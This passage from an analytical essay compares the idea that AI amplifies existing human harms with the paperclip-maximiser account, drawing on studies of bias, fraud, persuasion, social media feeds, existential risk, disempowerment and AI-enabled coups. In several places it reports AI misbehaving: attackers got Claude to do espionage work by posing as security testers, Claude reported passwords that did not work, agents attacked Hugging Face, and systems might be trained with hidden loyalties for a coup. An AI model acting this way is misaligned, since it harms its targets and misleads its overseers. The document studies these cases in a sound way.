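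Even so, the thesis doesn't fit perfectly. Some users must have got the idea from seeing other people's requests, so Grok helped to spread the intent as well as carry it out. The drop after 8 January may also be smaller than it looks. Conger and colleagues report that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private, where outsiders can't count them.

### Discrimination

Writers on algorithmic bias use the word "amplify" freely. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with nine people who work on AI, begins by stating that AI systems amplify long-standing social inequity. A few pages later, it makes the more careful claim that they frequently reproduce inequities and "in some cases" amplify them. Software can reproduce a bias without amplifying it, as when lending software turns down exactly the applicants a prejudiced loan officer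 would have turned down.

The people Malone-Gawu interviewed had seen bias arise from unequal historical data, from designs that left some groups out, and from employers who valued speed over ethical reflection. Their accounts help explain why biased systems reach the market, but nine interviews can't establish how often software discriminates or whether people would discriminate less than it does.

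Malone-Gawu also cites the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reported a 56% rise in AI-related incidents. Such counts rise when more organisations use AI and when journalists pay more attention to it, even if each system is as fair as before. They also don't measure the scale of each incident. The OECD database has a single entry for three million Grok images, which would count the same as one wrongful arrest.

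Audits of particular systems are more informative. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study, which Malone-Gawu cites, of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy objective for how ill they were. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The study showed that the software was unfair. But the unequal spending came from people's decisions, and the same people might well have chosen patients just as unfairly by hand. To show that software amplifies discrimination, an auditor would have to compare its decisions with the ones people made, or would have made, about the same cases.

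That comparison could go either way. A company can test a hiring program on thousands of invented applications in an afternoon, change it, and test it again, which it can't do with a hiring manager.

Software can make discrimination worse even when it is no more biased than the people it replaces. In a hypothetical case, ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of the qualified applicants from some group, and their recruiters make these mistakes independently. All ten would reject only about one of these applicants in 170,000. If the employers all switch to the same screening program, which wrongly rejects the same 30% everywhere, then three in ten can't get a job with any of them. An audit of a single employer would find no change, so a system's average bias can be the wrong thing to measure.

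### Hacking, and help for beginners

AI came up in only 16 of the 3,611 complaints the FBI received about ransomware, which is software that locks victims out of their computers until they pay, and those 16 complaints recorded no losses. These figures may understate AI's role, because ransomware victims are poorly placed to notice it. Someone who receives a call from a cloned voice at least hears what the AI produced, but a company whose files no longer open can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot to write the program. The FBI also warns that its figure for ransomware losses in general is artificially low, since some organisations never state an amount and others report directly to its field offices.

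AI companies can see more, because attackers who use their products leave records. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators got Claude, Anthropic's model, to do most of the technical work by posing as security testers. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which sells Claude, including for defence against such attacks.

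Spies backed by a large state could have attacked the same organisations by hand, though probably fewer at a time, so AI saved them labour. It would be more worrying if AI gave the necessary skill to people who lack it, because there are far more of them than there are skilled attackers. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents have much of this skill, but nobody was trying to obtain it from them.

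The best experiment on whether AI can help beginners do skilled work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to choose. Biological attacks are much rarer than fraud, but the trial, unlike the fraud statistics, included a comparable group without AI.

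In the trial, five of the 76 beginners with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and wrong materials for the hardest tasks, and beginners may not have been able to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end of the trial, people with language models thought the models were less useful than they had near the start, while people without them had become more convinced that the models would have helped.

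Language models may still make a difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and one more success in the language model group would have made the counts equal. There were also signs that the models helped. In growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with a language model and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The language model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

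The trial therefore makes a very large benefit to beginners unlikely, at least for those tasks and those models. It did not measure what trained biologists could do with the same help. Newer models may be better at the tasks where the old ones failed, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Persuasion, elections and surveillance

Experiments provide strong evidence that AI is better than people at political persuasion, but there is much weaker evidence that this has changed anything outside the experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI or a person for about 14 minutes,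 and rated it again. Nobody told them which they had been talking to. A control group chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

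The debaters, four of them former world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually in the first two studies, and none appeared more persuasive than the AI.

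The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its average reply ran to 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI amplified an old method of persuasion, giving people reasons and facts, by doing more of it. Unfortunately, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were nearly as likely to suspect an honest partner of lying as a dishonest one.

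A fourth experiment tested behaviour instead of opinion. Participants talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

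The number of voters a chatbot reaches then matters more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign got 1% of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, and the effect on them faded to 1.9 points by election day, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.02 points. Participants in the experiments were also paid to have the conversation. A campaign might do better by talking to the same people repeatedly, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects would build up. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a set of 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience.

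Studies of deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound) in elections support the same caution. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found that many were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made convincing substitutes for the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their method shares a weakness with the FBI's, because it would miss a deepfake that fooled everybody. But they do consider what would have happened without AI, and in most of the 78 cases the result appears to be roughly the same.

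Surveillance is the hardest of these harms to measure because those who conduct it have good reasons not to publish figures. Secret police once needed staff to listen to each recording and read each letter, which limited how many people they could watch. Software that can listen and read removes much of that limit. In ordinary policing, Malone-Gawu describes predictive tools that learn from past arrests and so reproduce the racial pattern of earlier surveillance. This explains where such tools direct police attention, but not whether they increase the amount of it. The forecasters in the biology trial also had a convincing mechanism, and they were badly wrong about the size of its effect.

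### Harms that may be new in kind

Some harms from AI have no obvious earlier version to amplify. One candidate is emotional dependence, where someone relies on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it damages the rest of their life. People have long become attached to singers and television characters who don't know they exist, but a chatbot can remember a user's bad day and ask about it at any hour.

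The intent that the chatbot would be amplifying is hard to find. The user wants comfort and gets it. The company wants the user to come back, which is different from wanting the user to be unable to stay away. If the company knows that some of its most loyal customers are unwell and changes nothing, the amplification thesis covers the harm well. If nobody has noticed, the harm comes from neither human intent nor any aim of the chatbot's, and the toy model does not cover it.

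As with fraud, it is hard to know what would have happened without AI. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they are lonely, so if a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier, we can't tell from it whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Without a chatbot, a lonely person might have phoned a friend or spent the evening drinking.

The question of who holds the power to persuade is probably an old one, though it looks new. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for, and would gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it. Newspaper owners have long had similar power. AI might give it to fewer people and make it more effective, as the thesis that AI amplifies existing harms would predict.

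Price-fixing is a harder case. Sharp and colleagues note that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices above the competitive level through tacit collusion. Sellers have always wanted higher prices, but a traditional cartel needs people to knowingly reach an agreement. If two programs settle on high prices by trial and error, customers pay just as much even though nobody has agreed to anything. The wish for profit explains why the sellers bought the programs, but nobody planned the collusion, and an investigator would find only that each firm had instructed its software to earn more.

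## Cases that both accounts explain

Recommender systems are software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each user of a website sees. People who worry about existing harms blame them for spreading anger and falsehood, while those who worry about superintelligence use them as an early example of a machine with the wrong goal.

### Clicks, and who asked for them

Most AI follows what Stuart Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this model can't be relied on outside the laboratory, because people can almost never specify what they want completely and correctly. Perhaps his clearest example is the software that selects content on social media, which typically maximises clicks or something similar. Russell claims that it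 will learn not only what each person likes but also how to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He says this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries.

Suppose a man clicks on half the gardening posts he sees, but would click on nine in ten posts attacking a political party if he came to hate it. A feed that turned him into a partisan would get more clicks from him, though nobody at the company wanted that to happen. This resembles the paperclip story on a small scale, except that the company can switch the feed off at any time.

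The economist Maximilian Kasy objects to this way of describing the problem. In Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines*, an extract from his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, he points out that somebody has to choose what an AI system maximises, and in a capitalist society that is usually the owners of capital. He argues that when AI harms people, the algorithm has usually succeeded at its task, but its objective is good for the people who control the data, computers, expertise and energy, and bad for everyone else. He proposes democratic control of AI's objectives, from the workplace to the whole world.

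Russell and Kasy could agree about what a feed does and still disagree about whether it has gone wrong. On Russell's account, the engineers set the feed to maximise clicks because they couldn't specify what people value. On Kasy's account, the feed does what its owners wanted, which was to earn revenue from clicks. One test would be to offer a company a better measure of what its users value, at a cost of 5% of its revenue. Accepting would show that the company had only lacked a good measure, while refusing would show that its interests conflict with those of its users.

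Russell's remedy is a machine that starts out uncertain about human preferences, learns about them from people's behaviour, and therefore has a reason to let people correct it. This doesn't resolve Kasy's concern, because a machine that learned the preferences of a company's owners perfectly might go on maximising clicks. Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should weigh the interests of several people. Kasy's remedy of democratic control leaves Russell's concern unresolved too. A city council could vote democratically to have software minimise hospital waiting lists, and the software might shorten them by making them harder to join.

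### What the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical account of when an incomplete objective does harm. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score on that objective.

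If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will have fallen to its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by trading a little of it for more of an attribute the proxy includes. Maximising the score therefore causes this damage even if the machine has no hostility toward what it ruins.

Suppose a website has 10 units of effort to divide between clicks, c, and accuracy, a. The true value to its readers is √c + √a, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The site starts with 2 units on clicks, then installs software that maximises clicks alone.

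| Clicks (c) | Accuracy (a) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the software improves the site, and anyone who checked at (5, 5) would conclude that clicks were an excellent measure. After that point it reduces the site's value, and beyond (8, 2) readers are worse off than before anyone installed it.

An incomplete proxy doesn't always end this badly. If clicks mattered three times as much to readers (a true value of 3√c + √a), going all the way to (10, 0) would raise the true value from 7.07 to 9.49. The software would only slightly overshoot the best point, (9, 1), where the true value is 10.

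Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers situations in which pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and limited resources together often create such situations. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will then eventually reduce value to any given level, however low, provided that some neglected attribute can fall far enough. In the table, accuracy can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. The paperclip story is frightening largely because the neglected attributes include human survival.

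An objective that rewards the right goal can still fail if it also rewards a stage on the way to that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine that earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but must then spend a long time elsewhere before it can return. To use invented numbers, a machine that can reach a 100-point goal once every 50 steps earns an average of 2 points a step. If the designers also give it 5 points a step for staying at an earlier stage, it will stay there forever. A feed that rewards clicks because they usually lead to worthwhile reading could have the same flaw.

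The theorem assumes that nobody changes the objective, but real companies often adjust theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the proxy covers what currently matters most and the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. People must also keep the ability to change the machine's objective, an ability that Bostrom's superintelligence would take away.

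In the illustration, someone has to look at the site and stop the software at (5, 5). The model rests on the assumption that this person wants what the readers want. If the owner cares only about clicks, the proxy covers everything that matters to the owner, who has no reason to stop the software before (10, 0). The mathematics therefore supports Russell's account of how a feed could do harm but doesn't show whether the harm is a mistake.

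### What feeds do to their users

Researchers have tested whether feeds select worse material than people would choose for themselves, and whether this material changes the people who read it. The evidence that feeds select worse material is stronger.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. Each user rated, in random order, the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the opposing political side (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

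Readers liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political posts less than the recent political posts (by 0.18), which counts against the view that feeds simply give people what they want. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by what users said they wanted, the selection became less hostile, mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's wishes therefore explain some of the hostility, as the amplification thesis would predict.

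*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment on whether such posts change people. The researchers rearranged the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing contempt for opponents or for democratic rules. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

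People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt colder by 2.48. The shifts are small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each equals at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible range for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

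In large studies during the 2020 American election, researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment that changed how much users saw from sources on their own political side also found no effect.

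Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest a reason. Switching a feed off may come too late if it has already changed which accounts people follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. People who had been using the algorithmic feed showed no political change when they left it. But when users of the chronological feed switched to the algorithm, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also started following more conservative accounts, and users who later left the algorithm kept following such accounts.

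The effect of switching on X's default feed was measured in only about 1,200 people, who were unusual in having avoided it. Neither switching it on nor switching it off affected hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues' results therefore agree with those of the Meta studies on polarisation, though not on political opinions in general.

These results can be reconciled, because Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one especially hostile kind of post, while switching between whole feeds changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. But no experiment of this kind can show what feeds have done to a country, because it changes only the participants' feeds. If feeds reward anger for years, people may learn to write angrier posts, which also reach users of the chronological feed. The long-term effect could be much larger than the experiments found, but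 people could also get bored with angry posts.

Russell's bolder claim, that feeds learn to make people more predictable, is still untested. The nearest evidence is that X's algorithm led people to follow accounts that continued to shape what they saw. But a feed could do this just by recommending accounts, without favouring changes that make its users easier to predict.

The experiments also bear on Kasy's objection. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they shared posts. If hostile posts bring in so little, a company would lose little money by removing many of them, and its failure to do so looks more like neglect than greed. However, a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about differences far too small for this study to detect. Elon Musk's politics cannot fully explain what the algorithm promotes either. *Rabble-Rousers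 in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment by Twitter on about two million users, which found that its algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Twitter published those results before Musk bought the company.

### Corporations as paperclip maximisers

If a feed does harm because its owner wants money, one might call the company the real paperclip maximiser. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued this in a 2017 essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He thought technology executives who imagined an AI destroying everything for a single goal were describing how their own companies behaved. In a talk the same year, *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations a very old and slow kind of AI.

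Much of the comparison between a company and the paperclip maximiser holds. A company can pursue profit single-mindedly even if everyone who works there has other concerns, because it tends to replace managers who let those concerns reduce its profits. It has reasons to gather resources and resist interference, as instrumental convergence predicts. In 2021, when Australia proposed making Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the dispute to illustrate how hard it is for governments to deal with such companies.

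But that dispute ended in an agreement, unlike the paperclip story. Companies exist because the law allows them to, and courts can fine them, break them up or send their directors to prison. Companies also usually need customers who want what they sell and workers willing to make it. These people can refuse, resign or telephone a journalist, so the loose structure that keeps corporations outside Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also makes them safer.

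Chiang offered the comparison between companies and AI as a reason to worry about companies instead of imaginary machines. Russell uses a similar comparison for almost the opposite purpose. In a footnote, he cites Danny Hillis's analogy between uncontrollable AI systems and fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future, as further evidence that badly specified objectives are dangerous. Russell's use seems at least as reasonable. If societies struggle to restrain slow organisations made of people, they have little reason to be relaxed about faster ones made of software. However, company law is evidence that people can at least partly restrain a powerful agent with a narrow goal.

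The comparison also becomes more accurate as companies replace their staff with AI, because a company keeps the same aim but loses people who might have stopped it. If a mining company orders 40 drivers to dump waste in a river at night, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that somebody will. If the trucks drive themselves and only five supervisors know about the order, the chance falls to 23%.

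### Existential risk factors

AI that merely amplifies human aims could also contribute to a catastrophe on the scale of the paperclip story. It could do so as an existential risk factor, which is something that raises an existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead countries to build and use weapons that do. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that some effects of present AI are existential risk factors.

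In one of their chains, social media companies select posts for engagement, which spreads false and divisive material. People then trust public institutions less and disagree about basic facts. When a severe pandemic comes, fewer people accept vaccines or quarantine, and politicians can't agree on a response. The disease kills far more people than it otherwise would have, and in the worst case humanity never recovers.

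The weakest link is between feeds and a public that can't act together. The experiments found modest effects at most, and they measured feelings and opinions rather than whether people would stay at home in an epidemic. The last step is also very large, since a badly handled pandemic can kill millions without threatening humanity's survival.

Another chain of events starts with rivalry between countries or companies over AI. Each fears falling behind and so spends less time on safety, and eventually one of them builds a very capable system that it can't control. The amplification account covers the first stage of this disaster, in which ordinary human competition leads to the mistake, and the paperclip account covers the second, in which a machine with the wrong goal does the damage. The uncertain step is from haste to loss of control, because it depends on how hard alignment is.

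Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect these effects in a diagram and suggest that rivalry between states deserves particular attention, because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They admit that such comparisons are "speculative at best", and counting the risks a factor affects is a poor way to measure danger because it ignores how large each risk is. A factor that raises five risks of 0.01% by a tenth adds about 0.005 percentage points in total, while one that raises a single 5% risk by a tenth adds 0.5 points. They also set aside most of AI's benefits. If AI speeds up vaccine design enough, it could reduce the danger from pandemics overall.

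### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms build up until the systems that hold a society together can no longer absorb a shock.

In the accumulative case, manipulation makes people distrust what they read, surveillance and discrimination make them distrust their governments, and insecure software spreads through hospitals, banks and power stations. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since a government that people distrust will struggle to regulate anything. A trigger, such as a large cyberattack on electricity grids, then does damage that a healthy society would have repaired. This society collapses instead, and the collapse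 spreads to others that depend on it.

If existing harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, people who study either one have a reason to care about the other. This would also explain why nobody may be able to identify when the danger began. The weakest part of the argument is the step from collapse to permanent collapse. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War within a few decades. An existential catastrophe would have to prevent recovery everywhere and for good. Accumulated harms might do that if they also left behind a lasting tyranny or an uninhabitable environment, but their size alone would not be enough.

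A critic can also object that the argument leaves out repair. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people fix them. A society that suffers ten new problems a year and fixes eight has 40 unsolved after twenty years, but one that can fix ten never has a backlog. Kasirzadeh's account therefore needs both a list of harms and evidence about the rate of repair, which is much harder to gather.

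### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of human influence. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

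The chain begins when companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wages become a small part of the economy, and governments get most of their revenue by taxing companies that run AI. Governments also use AI to administer the law and defend the country. They then serve those companies' needs more than the needs of citizens, who can no longer threaten to strike or withhold their taxes. By the time people object, they have lost the means to reverse the change, even though no machine had to deceive anyone or seize power.

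The argument's weakest assumption is that governments stop serving citizens once they no longer need them. Countries that live on oil revenue provide a rough test, because their governments also depend little on taxing people's work. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Toyama would probably say that oil amplified the institutions each country already had. If so, governments in countries with strong institutions might keep serving their citizens after AI takes over most of the work, though every oil state so far has still needed human soldiers and officials.

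Another question is why voters would let this happen if their AI systems did what they were told, since they could tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, so a country that insisted on human officials would fall behind one that did not. This is a serious problem where countries are close rivals, but competition is rarely so fierce that a country must spend everything on growth, and rich countries already pay for pensions and public parks.

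Neither account explains this case completely. Each institution pursues an ordinary aim, such as lower costs, and tolerates its own small part of the harm. Together they produce a result that nobody wants, so the case isn't, in any simple sense, the amplification of an existing aim. It doesn't fully fit the paperclip maximiser account either, because no system has a goal of its own that produces the result.

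### Seizing power with AI

Someone might also take power from people on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. This case belongs in the top right of the earlier grid, which covers human aims and future technology.

Anyone who attempts a coup needs help from many people, and some of them may refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this obstacle if governments and armies came to rely on it for work that soldiers, officials and analysts now do, and a few people then gained control of the systems. A head of state might openly demand that the systems obey him personally, a developer might secretly train them to be loyal to someone, or a company might keep its most capable system for its own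 leaders. The people in control could use the systems to overcome resistance and then to stay in power, with far fewer human subordinates who might turn against them.

The amplification thesis explains nearly all of this, since the ambition is ancient and AI supplies the followers. The weakest part of the plot is its need for machines that obey extremely reliably, even in dangerous and unfamiliar situations, and whose secret loyalty survives testing and further training. OpenAI could not keep its agents from attacking Hugging Face, so it is doubtful that any developer could build such machines today. But progress in making AI obedient increases the danger from an ambitious leader while reducing the danger from a disobedient machine.

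A critic can reply that rival companies, other branches of government and foreign countries would have their own AI systems and would probably notice the plot. Davidson and colleagues worry that one developer could use AI to speed up its own research and get so far ahead that these rivals might not be able to resist. How likely that is depends on how quickly such a lead could grow and how long it could stay secret.

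They recommend that developers build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several institutions. Such systems would have to refuse even the people in charge, which is hard to reconcile with the demand that AI should always accept human control. Suppose a president tells a military AI system that terrorists have taken over the parliament and orders it to clear the building. A human officer could phone someone inside, but the system may have only the president's word and would have to decide whether to believe him.

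## What experts who disagree about AI risk disagree about

Two experts considering the same chain of events, such as the one from angry feeds to a failed pandemic response, can disagree about whether it will happen, whether each step would cause the next, or how much the outcome matters. More evidence would help resolve only some of these disagreements. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted doubts about AI risk by the type of mistaken thinking they saw in each, which doesn't much help a reader who hasn't decided which side is mistaken. Other researchers have tried to find where the two sides' reasoning diverges without judging which side is right.

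### Optimists and pessimists on one podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised each guest's views and extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

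The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (how things are or have been), forecast (how things will be), causal (one thing leads to another), evaluative (something is good or bad) and definitional (a word covers some things and not others). For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise the guest had left unstated.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent in 7,526 pairs, or 82%. For each of these pairs, the researchers looked for the premises that clashed and asked which clashes would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The clashes that didn't depend on any other are the root disagreements.

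One pair consists of the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them, three of which were roots:

- **A forecast.** LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards to a system as smart as a cat before they build a smarter one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The four clashes that are not roots all depend on this one.
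- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks people could use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance.
- **A factual claim.** LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy's premise about second chances implies that this history is no guide to a disaster nobody could recover from.

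Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement isn't about values. The third root also shows that the categories are less precise than the percentages below suggest. The history of countermeasures is a matter of fact, but another reader might have called this root a forecast, because nobody can look up whether that history will apply to a superintelligence.

Koçak and colleagues made the same comparison for job loss and AI's effect on human relationships, two risks that critics of the focus on extinction consider more urgent.

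| Root disagreements | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Facts made up 38.6% of the premises in arguments about existential risk but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. The guests mostly accepted each other's descriptions of the present but disagreed about what it would lead to.

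Values seem to matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, reports that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute such measurements, but he values contact with real people more, and a better survey of loneliness would not change that. This part of the study covers only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the greater role of values could be due to chance.

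### Where the amplification thesis turns up

The study's appendix groups the arguments by causal story. In the most common pessimistic story about existential risk, a misaligned superintelligence pursues its own goals and removes or displaces humanity. This story is close to the paperclip account and appears in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers.

The amplification thesis takes two forms. Eight speakers, with one chain each, argued that the danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own. Four speakers, also with one chain each, argued that the real risk is the amplification of social and economic harms such as bias, fraud and misinformation. Together these make up 12 of the 101 chains listed on the optimistic side.

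They are on the optimistic side because the study classifies conclusions by whether they are optimistic about existential risk in particular, and someone who thinks the real problem is fraud usually doubts that machines will wipe us out. A guest who expects AI to make society crueller and more unequal can therefore be in the same group as one who expects it to save humanity from nuclear war. The computer scientist Sergey Levine, for instance, concluded that current risks have more to do with unreliable systems and human misuse than with systems that are too capable. The models marked this conclusion as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

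The pessimists also worry about human misuse of AI. Seven speakers feared that a few organisations or states could use powerful AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently, and three feared that AI would help malicious people cause a catastrophe. A speaker who thinks the danger comes from human aims can therefore be on either side, depending on how bad they think the result could be.

### What the podcast study cannot show

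One host chose all the guests, and people who study discrimination or fraud for a living may have been a small minority of them. Language models also did nearly all the reading. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that language models had written. They also checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later step of finding where two arguments clash.

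A more important limit is that the study compares optimists with pessimists rather than people with different priorities, and its rules exclude differences of emphasis. If two people agree that AI-assisted fraud and human extinction are both real risks, but one would spend the next million dollars on fraud and the other on extinction, the method may find no disagreement between them.

Two guests, the economist Paul Krugman and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, reached conclusions that the models classified as incompatible. Krugman concluded that automation today is no different in kind from past shifts, while Ng concluded that talk of aligning very advanced AI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. The models identified no clashing premises, because Krugman was discussing what is happening to jobs and Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention. The figure of 11.1% for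 evaluative disagreements is therefore weak evidence of how far values explain disputes over which risk to put first.

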